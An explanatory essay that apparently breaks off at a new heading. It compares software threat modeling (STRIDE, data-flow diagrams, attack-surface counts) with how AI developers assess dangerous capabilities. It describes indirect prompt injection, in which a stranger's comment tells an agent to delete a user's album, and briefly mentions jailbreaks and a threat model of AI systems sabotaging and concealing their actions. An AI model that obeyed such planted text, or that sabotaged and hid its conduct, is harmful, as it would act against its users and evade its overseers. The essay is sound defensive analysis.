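# Threat modeling and security design review in software as a precedent for assessing AI capabilities

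## What do "threat model" and "design review" mean in software and in AI?

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what the system's builders will do about it. Software companies have treated threat modeling as a regular part of engineering since about 1999. They combine it with design review, in which people other than the designers examine a system's planned structure before or during building. Developers of advanced AI have since adopted the term. They write threat models for what their systems might enable, such as the making of a biological weapon, and test new systems with those in mind. Software engineers mostly consider what attackers could do to a product, while AI developers mostly consider what people could do to others with the product or what it could do on its own.

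### The basic terms

Suppose a small company runs a website where people upload photographs and share them with chosen friends. The photographs, the users' passwords and the site's ability to stay online are assets, meaning things worth protecting. An adversary is anyone who might act against those assets, such as a stalker or a bored vandal. In *The threats to our products*, a memo for Microsoft's product teams, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) defined a threat as "any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise" that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A stranger seeing a private photograph is a threat in this sense, and so is a disk failure that erases it. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible. The site would have one if it kept every photograph at a numbered web address and never checked who was requesting it. An attack is what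 the adversary does to exploit the vulnerability, in this case typing in one number after another.

Kohnfelder and Garg wanted teams to identify threats from the design first and look for vulnerabilities in the implementation afterwards. The photo company can write down the threat "a stranger sees a private photograph" before it has any code.

A mitigation is whatever the company does about a threat. Adam Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), listed four options in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard defence, invent a special one (with caution), or accept the risk in accordance with policy. Checking permissions on every request is a standard defence. It stops the stranger who types in numbers, but it doesn't stop a friend who has permission to see a photograph from taking a picture of the screen. The company has to accept that risk unless it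 gives up sharing altogether. Risk that remains after the safeguards, and that someone has accepted, is called residual risk. Kohnfelder and Garg had already thought it reasonable in many cases to leave a denial-of-service threat (making a system unavailable) without a defence, provided the team identified the case and gave its reasons.

In a design review, someone from outside the photo team reads the plan and asks how the server will know who is requesting a picture. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process at Microsoft. A product team asks the central security team for an adviser while it is still settling requirements. The adviser, called the "security buddy", reviews the plans, makes recommendations and stays with the project until release, when the security team also conducts a separate Final Security Review. The threat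 model shows these reviewers where the product needs a security feature and where code review and testing need special care. Lipner and Howard added that a team gains nothing from writing threat models if it takes no action on them.

### From a memo to a mandatory process

People modeled threats before 1999. Ed Amoroso's 1994 textbook, listed in Shostack + Associates' *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, covered attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, Kohnfelder and Garg added a structure for finding threats, built on six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. People outside Microsoft could not read their memo for more than a decade. Pressure to improve security grew inside the company in 2001, when two worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit its products and led some customers to reconsider using its web server.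 In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard, a security engineer there, recalls that the company then paused development of its .NET software to train everyone and look for security bugs. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all employees that, faced with a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security"; The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted the message in full. The "security pushes" of that spring fitted threat modeling, code review and testing into a short period late in the development of products such as Windows Server 2003. Lipner and Howard conceded that much of this work belonged in earlier phases. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which assigns security tasks to each phase of development, followed in 2004, according to Microsoft's *Sharing Security for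 Developers Industrywide* (2008). By March 2005 Microsoft was making the SDL mandatory for any software that handles personal data, runs in organisations or connects to a network, while stand-alone games for very young children were exempt.

### Two questions and three starting points

By 2008 Shostack was in charge of threat modeling within the SDL. He had given up on a single definition and instead recorded how people used the words. "Threat" could mean the person attacking a system or the thing that might go wrong. "Threat model" could be the answer to either of two questions.

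In the question "What's your threat model?", the term means a requirement. The photo company might reply that it defends against strangers on the internet and against its own users, but not against the staff of the firm that hosts its servers. From that one sentence, a customer learns what the company is promising. In "Can I see your threat model analysis?", the term refers to a document that lists the parts of the system, the threats to each part, and what the team has done about each threat. A reviewer can check it for gaps. Photographs could be stolen because the requirement left out the hosting staff, even if the analysis was careful, or because the analysis missed half the ways in, even if the requirement was sound. Shostack encouraged teams at Microsoft to open security discussions by asking to see the threat model, because the question created peer pressure to have a good one.

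He also separated approaches by where the analyst begins. In an asset-centred analysis, the photo company starts with the photographs and passwords and asks how each could be harmed, usually ranking the risks. In an attacker-centred analysis, it starts with the stalker or the thief and estimates their resources, skills and motives. In a software-centred analysis, it starts with its own design, follows the data from upload to storage to display, and asks what could go wrong at each point. Lipner and Howard's 2005 account begins with assets and the interfaces through which people reach them, while the method Shostack described in 2008 begins with a diagram of the software. Shostack did not think any one approach was the correct one, but he warned that makers of widely distributed software have difficulty making estimates about attackers, because different customers may face very different ones.

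### How AI developers use the words

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI models that can be used for a very wide range of tasks rather than a single one. Capability assessment means testing whether such a model can do things that would enable severe harm, and interpreting the results. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are required. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher threshold concerns models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

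A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tracks and what it does when a model reaches set thresholds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. The commitments differ in strength. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's framework has separated what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to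 follow the recommendations on its own.

Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. In it, Anthropic must analyse the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" for each threat model, which is called residual risk in software.

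A case from 2026 shows the parts working together. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. One way for a model to reach that level is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Four weeks later it released the model, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) placed it at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

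The biology tests in that card show how a threat model connects a test score to a danger. Nobody can directly test whether a novice would succeed in making a pathogen with Astra's help. OpenAI hypothesises that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially the unwritten kind, so it tests the model on laboratory troubleshooting. Astra scored about 56 percent on 322 virology questions, above the 31 percent threshold that OpenAI based on the performance of strong human experts. It passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four such tests, and as a precaution the company treats it as High. If the main obstacle is something other than laboratory skill, such as obtaining materials, the same scores mean much less.

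Shostack's two questions carry over fairly well. A threshold in Anthropic's policy is an answer to "what's your threat model?", since it specifies an actor, a kind of help and a harm. A reader who asks to see the analysis gets the Risk Report and the system card. Anthropic defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats", and it adjusts thresholds to fit them. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). For misuse, the starting point is mostly the attacker. Anthropic distinguishes its two weapons thresholds partly by who is seeking help, and for the higher one it pictures a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Shostack found this kind of estimate hard to make for widely distributed software, and a general-purpose model sold to the public has users at least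 as varied.

### The system as target and the system as means

Kohnfelder and Garg described threats by their effect on the product: someone reads its files, alters its data, shuts it down or takes control of it. Preventing these threats protects the people who rely on the product. But suppose a member of the photo service posts pictures of a neighbour's house, with the hours when it is empty, for burglars to use. Nobody has broken into the service and every permission check has worked as designed, yet the member has used it to harm someone who may not even have an account. Software engineers can describe such conduct in misuse cases, which are accounts of how someone uses a system to cause harm, but a list of threats to the service's own data would omit it.

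Capability assessment starts from this second situation. When a person gets help with a pathogen from an AI model, the harm falls on other people and not on the model. In other threat models, the AI system is itself the source of the harm, and no outside adversary is needed. Anthropic's policy covers systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act on their own and conceal it. Such systems might carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The 1999 memo describes a small forerunner of this threat, which Kohnfelder and Garg called trust abuse, where a program from a trusted maker violates its user's privacy, for example by sending profile data back to the maker without asking. They listed it among the threats that software alone could not completely address.

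The change of role affects what a mitigation can be. Fixing the missing permission check on the photo site removes nothing that users want, but a dangerous AI capability is often one that customers want. OpenAI argued in its August notice that models as skilled at hacking as Astra should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. The model retains the ability to do these tasks in both configurations, and the safeguards determine who can use it.

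A third use of "threat model" in AI concerns protecting an AI product against attack. The standard example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. The product is again the target, so the older vocabulary fits easily. The user's data is the asset, and the agent's tendency to follow instructions from strangers is the vulnerability. OpenAI reports on prompt injection and its capability thresholds in different parts of the Astra card. In its own tests of hidden instructions, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. This result concerns the safety of Astra's users and doesn't show whether Astra could help a novice make a weapon.

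The software and AI uses overlap in places. A security engineer would recognise a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, as an attack on a safeguard, but its purpose is to use the model against somebody else. Theft is similar. In its policy, Anthropic asks developers to argue that neither use of their products nor "theft of model weights", the learned numbers that make up a model, will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. To a software engineer, the weights are an asset and the loss is complete once the thief has them, but capability assessors have to treat the theft as an early step and analyse what the thief can do with the model.

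## How is a software threat model built and written down?

To produce the document a reviewer would ask to see, the photo company can follow the method Microsoft used in 2008. It has four steps: draw the system, list the threats, decide what to do about each one, and check the result. Earlier versions had as many as eleven steps. Shostack wanted ordinary engineers to be able to use the method, and he assumed that most of its users had received no more than two hours of training in it in the previous few years. Microsoft had also advised its engineers to "think like an attacker", but this meant nothing to many of them. To show security experts the difficulty, Shostack suggested they try thinking like a professional chef.

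### Drawing the system

The drawing is a data-flow diagram, and *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) sets out its symbols. A rectangle is an external entity, meaning a person or system outside the team's control. A circle is a process, or running code. Two parallel lines are a data store, such as a file or database, and an arrow is a data flow from one element to another. Microsoft added a dotted line for a trust boundary, where parts with different privileges meet.

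The photo site needs eleven elements, near the low end of the 10 to 150 that Shostack considered typical. The member's browser is an external entity. Two processes run on the company's server: a web application that answers requests and an image processor that makes a thumbnail of each new photograph. One data store holds the photographs, the accounts and the lists of who may see what. Seven data flows connect these four elements:

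1. The browser sends uploads and requests to the web application.
2. The web application sends pages and pictures to the browser.
3. The web application passes each new photograph to the image processor.
4. The image processor reports success or failure to the web application.
5. The image processor writes the photograph and its thumbnail to the store.
6. The web application sends queries and changes to the store.
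7. The store returns photographs and sharing lists to the web application.

The trust boundary runs between the browser and the server, so only flows 1 and 2 cross it.

A team that draws the wrong diagram will look for threats in the wrong places, so Hernan and colleagues offered rules for catching mistakes. Data can't appear from nowhere, and it can't pass from a person's head to a disk without a process to write it. Every data store needs a reader as well as a writer. The first draft of their example, a system that collects sales figures from a fictional company's sales force, broke this last rule. It showed figures going into an analysis database but nobody reading them, because the customer had never mentioned that step. The readers matter even if a designer considers them out of scope, because an employee with legitimate access to the database can also be an attacker.

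The second draft also replaced a detailed drawing of the salespeople's computers with plain rectangles, because an attacker can ignore the company's software and send the server anything, so the server can't rely on what that software would have done. Similarly, a member of the photo site who types photograph numbers into the address bar bypasses the site's web pages.

### Going through the elements

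Once the diagram is drawn, the team asks which of the six STRIDE categories apply to each element. Microsoft's teams used to brainstorm threats instead, but Shostack saw problems with completeness and repeatability even when experts did it. The newer technique, "STRIDE per element", uses a table that matches threats to diagram symbols. The table is shown below with examples from the photo site and the resulting count.

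| Threat category | Example | External entity | Process | Data flow | Data store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger signs in as a member | Yes | Yes | | |
| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | Someone alters a picture on its way to the server | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation: denying an action | A member uploads a picture and later denies it | Yes | Yes | | Logs only |
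| Information disclosure: exposing data to people without permission | A stranger sees a private photograph | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service: making the system unavailable | Someone fills the disk so that uploads fail | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one was not given | A member runs commands on the server | | Yes | | |
| Categories per element | | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
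| Elements in the diagram | | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Pairs to examine | 38 in all | 2 | 12 | 21 | 3 |

The arithmetic is 2×6 for the processes, 1×3 for the store, 1×2 for the browser and 7×3 for the flows. If the company added a log of who viewed which photograph, the log would add four pairs and the flow that writes to it would add three. Logs get one more category than other stores because someone who wants to deny an action has a reason to delete the record of it.

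According to Shostack, the table derives from an unpublished analysis by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard of vulnerabilities in a public catalogue and in the files of Microsoft's response centre. He did not claim that it applied everywhere, since it concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin, gives one reason to do so. A medical device with a configuration error could injure a patient, and none of the six categories covers physical harm.

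Teams don't always examine every pair. Microsoft's *Phase 2*, its 2012 guidance for the design phase, requires STRIDE only for elements that cross a trust boundary or connect to a flow that crosses one. On the photo site, this leaves the browser, the web application and flows 1 and 2, which make 14 pairs. The image processor is excluded, although it opens files made by strangers and a malformed file might exploit a flaw in it. If the team draws a second boundary around the image processor, the count rises to 32. Hernan and colleagues imagined a theorist who sees no need to examine anything inside a boundary and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. They sympathised with both. They would put most effort into the exposed flows but still look at the others.

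A pair doesn't specify an attack, so someone still has to think of one. In the sales example, Hernan and colleagues considered tampering on the flow from the sales force to the server by discussing how someone might alter the data in transit. They consulted a threat tree, a prepared breakdown of the ways a general threat can come about, only afterwards. The tree includes a question about replay, which means sending a valid message again. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same genuine figures twice, without altering anything in transit. They had overlooked this attack, although it was well known. Microsoft added newly discovered attacks to these trees so that later teams would not have to rediscover them.

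The advice to think like an attacker has since returned. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls this "the most important and difficult part of threat modeling" and warns that STRIDE may miss design flaws that only such thinking will catch. Researchers have run several experiments to measure how much the STRIDE categories help.

### From a pair to a bug report

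Take the pair "data store, information disclosure". In its current guidance, Microsoft asks that a written threat identify the person who exploits the vulnerability, any preconditions, what the person does, and the consequences. The photo team might write:

> A signed-in member who is not on a private photograph's sharing list, but who can guess its number, requests the photograph through the web application and sees it.

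The team now works down Shostack's four responses, starting with the one he preferred.

- **Redesign.** The web application could stop accepting photograph numbers altogether. The browser would ask for "the third picture in my list", and the server would work out which picture that is. A member could then no longer ask for a picture outside the list, but links that members send to each other would stop working.
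- **Standard mitigation.** The web application could check the sharing list on every request.
- **Unique mitigation.** The team could invent a way of scrambling the numbers so that nobody can guess them. Shostack advised caution here because naive approaches rarely work in security.
- **Acceptance.** The team could leave the threat alone if company policy allowed it, which is hard to imagine for a site that promises privacy.

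Suppose the company wants to keep the links and chooses the standard mitigation. A tester signs in as a second member and requests a photograph that its owner has shared with nobody. The server refuses. The tester then requests the thumbnail of the same photograph, and the server sends it, because the programmer added the check to the code for full-size pictures but forgot the code for thumbnails. The tester files a bug that describes the threat, gives it a severity and assigns it to a developer. The bug stays open until the server refuses both requests, and from then on the team runs the test automatically on each new version.

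Shostack recommended treating threats as bugs and mitigations as features, because developers understand both and organisations know how to handle them. In 2012 Microsoft recommended, but didn't require, a separate work item for each vulnerability in the model, so that testers could verify the mitigation. Under its current guidance, a threat model is incomplete until those items exist. Testers can also use the model to decide where to spend their time. In *Threat Models Improve Your Security Process*, Howard proposed using it to set priorities for code review and for fuzz testing (feeding a program malformed input). On the photo site, the image processor would be an obvious candidate.

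### What the finished document holds

When the team has worked through the pairs, its document might contain the following.

| Part | The photo company's entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The web application, image processor and store, but not members' own devices |
| Diagram | Eleven elements, with a trust boundary between browser and server |
| Assumptions | The hosting firm's staff are honest; the purchased image library contains no malicious code |
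| Threats | The unauthorised viewer above, and every other threat the team found |
| Mitigations | A sharing-list check on each request, with links to its test and bug |
| Accepted risks | A friend with permission can photograph the screen |
| Owner | The engineer who updates the document when the design changes |
| Sign-off | A developer, a tester and a program manager |

Under Microsoft's 2012 requirements, a threat model had to contain diagrams, assets, vulnerabilities, mitigations, the team's assumptions and the outside components the system relied on. At least one developer, one tester and one program manager had to approve the model, but all three could belong to the team that wrote it. Outside scrutiny came from a separate design review with a security adviser, which some low-risk components could skip.

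The assumptions deserve as much attention as the threats. Hernan and colleagues observed that threats often appear only when someone joins two systems, because the combination violates an assumption made by the designers of one of them. A program written for an office network may have no protection against strangers, which becomes dangerous once someone connects it to the internet. Microsoft's current guidance gives "all authenticated users have benign intent" as an example of an assumption to challenge. The photo company would be wrong to make that assumption, since a member with an ordinary account can post the hours when a neighbour's house is empty.

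In validation, the last of the four steps, the team checks that it has considered the STRIDE threats for each element, that each threat has a mitigation, and that the final diagram matches the final code. Individuals sign to confirm that the model includes all the trust boundaries and accurately describes what the team is building. When Shostack wrote, Microsoft couldn't fully automate the comparison between diagram and code. If a programmer adds a feature that emails whole albums and nobody updates the diagram, none of the 38 pairs will cover it, so Microsoft recommended in 2012 that every request to change an approved design include an assessment of whether the change alters the threats or weakens a mitigation.

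A threat model can pass all these checks and still be poor. Hernan and colleagues knew of no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality, and they could not prove that components which each resist spoofing will still resist it when combined. But they reported that in nearly every case where Microsoft teams used the method, the teams found a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. This report is Hernan and colleagues' impression of their own method, without a comparison group.

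### Counting the ways in

Managers can't tell from a list of threats whether the next version of a product will be safer than the current one. When Howard put that question to several respected security academics, none could answer it. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) proposes counting the features that attackers can try to exploit, whether or not those features contain flaws. Howard compares them to banks, which will always attract robbers but don't all have a weakness.

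He studied old vulnerabilities to find the features attackers had used to get in, and identified 17 kinds for Windows, including open network connections, programs that start by default, guest accounts and files that anyone may change. He gave each kind a weight between 0.1 for a low threat and 1.0 for a severe one. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9. Adding Microsoft's web server to the 2003 version raised the score only to 188.8, while the equivalent addition to Windows NT 4 had raised it from 316.9 to 597.9.

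Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), added three kinds of feature and published the weights. The score is a plain sum:

attack surface = Σ (weight of each exposed feature)

An open socket, a point where a program listens for network traffic, counts 1.0. A service, a program that runs in the background, counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. An enabled account counts 0.7, plus 0.9 if it is a guest account. Suppose the photo company's server has three open sockets, one service that starts by default and runs with administrator rights, and an enabled guest account. Its score is 3.0 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 6.7. If the company closes one socket, removes the service's administrator rights and disables the guest account, the score falls to 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2.

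Exposure of this kind matters in practice. Howard's *Attack Surface* (2004) describes a flaw in an obsolete encryption protocol. Both Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 contained the faulty code. Windows 2000 web servers that used encryption were vulnerable by default, but Windows Server 2003 was not, because Microsoft had switched the protocol off. Howard advised teams to count exposed features every week and to find out why whenever the count rose. In his example, a product gained an application account within a month, and the account turned out to have administrator rights.

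The totals are much less informative than the individual counts. Howard and colleagues pointed out that two systems can receive the same score while being open to quite different attacks, if one has many instances of one kind of feature and none of another, and the second has the reverse. They also warned against comparing Windows with Linux, since both the features and the threats differ. Even versions of Windows are hard to compare. Windows NT 4 with its web server scored 395.4 after administrators had followed Microsoft's security checklist, and the Code Red worm did not affect machines configured this way. Windows 2000 as shipped had a lower score, 342.2, but Code Red infected it. The score also doesn't account for the quality of the code or for features the owner switches on after the measurement.

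Pratyusa Manadhata, a student of Wing's, worked with her on a version that relies less on hand-picked weights. It divides the damage an attacker could do through a feature by the effort needed to reach it. The calculation covers methods (the functions that receive or send data), channels (such as sockets) and data items (such as files that outsiders can write), with a separate sum for each:

attack surface = (Σ damage/effort for methods, Σ damage/effort for channels, Σ damage/effort for data)

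For a method, the damage depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Suppose the photo company rates administrator privileges at 5 and ordinary ones at 2, and rates the effort of getting a member's account at 2 and an administrator's at 5. An upload function that runs with administrator privileges and is open to every member scores 5/2 = 2.5. An account deletion function that runs with the same privileges but is open only to administrators scores 5/5 = 1. The two methods total 3.5, so with one channel at 1 and one writable file at 0.5, the result is (3.5, 1, 0.5). Running the upload function with ordinary privileges lowers the result to (2, 1, 0.5).

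Keeping three separate numbers avoids adding sockets to files, but the numbers still depend on someone's ratings. If the company had rated the damage from administrator privileges at 10, the same change would have taken the first number from 7 to 3, a fall of 57 percent instead of 43, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Professionals also disagree about what "attack surface" means, as Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues found when they reviewed the literature in *Attack Surface Definitions*.

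### Counting an AI agent's tools and inputs

An AI agent is a model connected to tools it can act with, and its developers can count those tools. Suppose the photo company installs an agent that reads members' emails, looks up their accounts and can delete photographs. The tools are like methods, the mailbox is a channel, and the agent's permissions are like privileges. If anyone who sends an email can cause a deletion through hidden instructions, the company might rate the damage at 5 and the effort at 1, for a score of 5. Requiring an employee to approve each deletion might raise the effort to 5 and lower the score to 1. Used this way, the metric gives a sensible comparison of two set-ups of the same agent, and a weekly count would show if someone had given the agent a new tool.

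The count is misleading when one tool does many things. Howard noticed in 2003 that a company could lower its score by putting many functions behind a single entry point, and he hoped that software engineers were "beyond such silly games". AI agents are commonly built this way. A developer who gives an agent a command line has added one tool, but the agent can use it to run any program its permissions allow. Language input raises the same problem, because a single text box accepts requests for both a birthday poem and help with a pathogen.

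Comparing two models is even harder. Howard and colleagues assumed that the systems being compared face the same threats, so they preferred to compare versions of one product. If the photo company replaces its agent's model with one that is far better at hacking, the count stays the same because the tools, permissions and inputs haven't changed. The damage ratings should change, but working out by how much would require testing what the new model can do, which is the capability assessment the count was supposed to inform. A model with no tools would score close to zero, even if it could help a novice troubleshoot a failed virology experiment.

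## Can a general-purpose AI model be drawn as a diagram with trust boundaries?

A developer can draw the software around an AI model, but the model appears as a single circle whose behaviour nobody has specified. This is a serious gap, because a data-flow diagram helps an analyst mainly by limiting the search for threats. The photo site's diagram has eleven elements, so the team had 38 pairs to examine and knew when it had finished. The method relies on each element having a known function. The image processor makes thumbnails, so the team can tell there is a fault if it starts sending emails. The method also relies on code that can enforce the boundary, such as the sharing-list check that every request for a photograph has to pass, however the member phrases it.

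### Older doubts about the diagrams

Researchers found faults in these diagrams before language models were common. In 2006, Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr warned in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* that an informal drawing may leave out entry points that exist in the code. In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) valued the simple notation and the option of splitting a process into smaller ones. But they found that the diagrams lack precise security concepts and a description of the data, and don't show what security an application gets from the layers beneath it or where each part is located. The first two gaps matter most for AI.

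"Trust boundary" is an imprecise concept. Some people draw the boundary between levels of privilege, some around the parts they assume an attacker can't reach, and some around the machines on one local network. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack proposed a fourth meaning, in which a boundary separates parties through some control and is "instantiated by the control". On this reading, a dotted line on a diagram marks a boundary only if a working control enforces it.

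The description of data is incomplete because an arrow doesn't show whether the receiving process will treat what arrives as data or as code. Sion and colleagues gave the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. An arrow labelled "search term" looks the same whether or not the site is open to this attack.

The diagrams may also help less than their users believe. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students to sort real threats from fabricated ones. The data-flow diagram made no significant difference for students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts. However, the students were checking a finished list, which is easier than finding threats. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues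 (2020), in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, observed that more detailed diagrams would be easier to reason about but would lose the simplicity that leads people to adopt them.

### Drawing an agent

Take the photo company's email agent again. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes the loop at the centre of such agents, in which a program called a wrapper stands between the model and everything else. With a document search and a memory added, one request might run like this:

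1. A member emails a question about a picture.
2. The wrapper assembles the model's input from the system prompt (the company's standing instructions), the email, comments that other members have left under the picture, notes from memory, and a list of the available tools.
3. The model returns text in a special format that names a tool, such as the account lookup.
4. The wrapper runs the tool and sends the result to the model.
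5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model returns an ordinary reply. The wrapper sends this to the member and may save a note to memory.

Nearly all of this fits the standard symbols. The member is an external entity, the wrapper and the tools are processes, and the system prompt, the comments and the memory are data stores. The company can state what each does, and it can draw a trust boundary in front of the deletion tool because ordinary code in the tool can check permissions and reject requests.

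On the diagram, the model is one more circle, and the STRIDE table assigns it the same six threat categories as the image processor. But nobody can write down its function as they can for a program that makes thumbnails. It turns text into other text, which may be a polite reply, a computer program or advice on growing a virus. Threat modelers usually split a vague circle into smaller ones, but a model consists of layers of learned numbers, and no designer gave each layer a specific job.

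Rescorla traces the difference to how developers make the two kinds of system. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, so its behaviour is largely predictable despite their mistakes. Developers train a model towards the behaviour they want, but they can't reliably predict what it will do with a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. When the photo site's server refused the tester's request for a private photograph, the company could expect the same refusal until someone changed the code, whereas a model that refuses a request may later agree to it if it is worded differently.

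### Instructions and data in one input

Now suppose a stranger comments on a shared picture and includes an instruction for any AI assistant to delete the whole album. Later the album's owner asks the agent a harmless question about the picture. The wrapper fetches the comment along with everything else, and the model may respond by requesting the deletion. This is an indirect prompt injection. The stranger never contacted the agent, and the comment reached the model through a data flow the designers intended.

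The attack resembles SQL injection, which programmers can prevent with parameterised queries. These send the command and the search term to the database separately, so the database never interprets the term as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text before it, including both the system prompt and the stranger's comment. Developers can put markers around the comment, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that such markers "do not create a hard security boundary". Older threat models distinguished the movement of information from the control of which instructions run, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) treats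 the two as a single "task flow" for agents.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, gave a mathematical argument that this weakness is built into the usual design. Imagine an inspector who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest error rate the inspector can achieve is

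error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the representations of trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.9, the best possible guess is still wrong 5 percent of the time. The error is zero only if the representations don't overlap, and they always overlap at the point where text enters the model, because words such as "you" and "write" occur in both instructions and comments. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the representations also overlap in the deeper layers. Their result rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention from inside the model, but it doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed. It also doesn't apply when a separate program decides whether the agent may use a tool.

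Some researchers have tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the numerical representation of every token that the surrounding software has labelled as data. A stranger can't forge this label by writing a comment. Averaged over several fairly small models, the success rate of hidden instructions fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. The remaining failures are unsurprising, because the model still has to learn from training what to do with the label.

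The strongest commercial models now resist most of these attacks. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. This is a large gain for users of agents, but a security engineer would consider a permission check that failed this often broken, because attackers can keep trying. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

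### Microsoft's revised account

Microsoft, which had done most to spread the diagrams, published two posts in February 2026 on why AI changes the analysis. In the post on extending its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to AI, Microsoft wrote that AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones assumed by traditional SDL". Unsafe input can enter through prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, memory, model updates and outside interfaces. Once everything is in the same context, a company has trouble enforcing rules about who may see a piece of data and for what purpose. If the photo company's agent looks up a member's address to confirm her identity, the address is in the same context as the stranger's comment.

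The other post, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, names three traits behind the change. The first is nondeterminism. The same input can produce different outputs, so analysts have to consider a range of behaviour, including rare but severe failures. The second is a bias towards following instructions, which comes from training models to be helpful and makes them easier to manipulate. The third is expansion through tools and memory, which lets a failure in one component spread quickly to others.

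Some of these traits undermine the diagram more than others. Nondeterminism is only part of why a model is hard to predict, since a developer could make it give the same answer to the same input every time and still not know how it would answer a new one. The diagram can include new tools and memories, although someone has to keep it up to date. The bias towards following instructions undermines the diagram most, because any text that reaches the model could act as a command.

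Microsoft's phrase about dissolving trust zones describes the model's input well but is too strong for the whole product. In the second post, the company treats prompt assembly as a "first-class security boundary". In its current guidance, *Complete AI threat modeling*, it still asks teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions. Microsoft's expectations of mitigations have changed more, as it now advises teams to limit the damage a misbehaving model can do and regards some residual risk as normal for such systems.

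### Boundaries around the model

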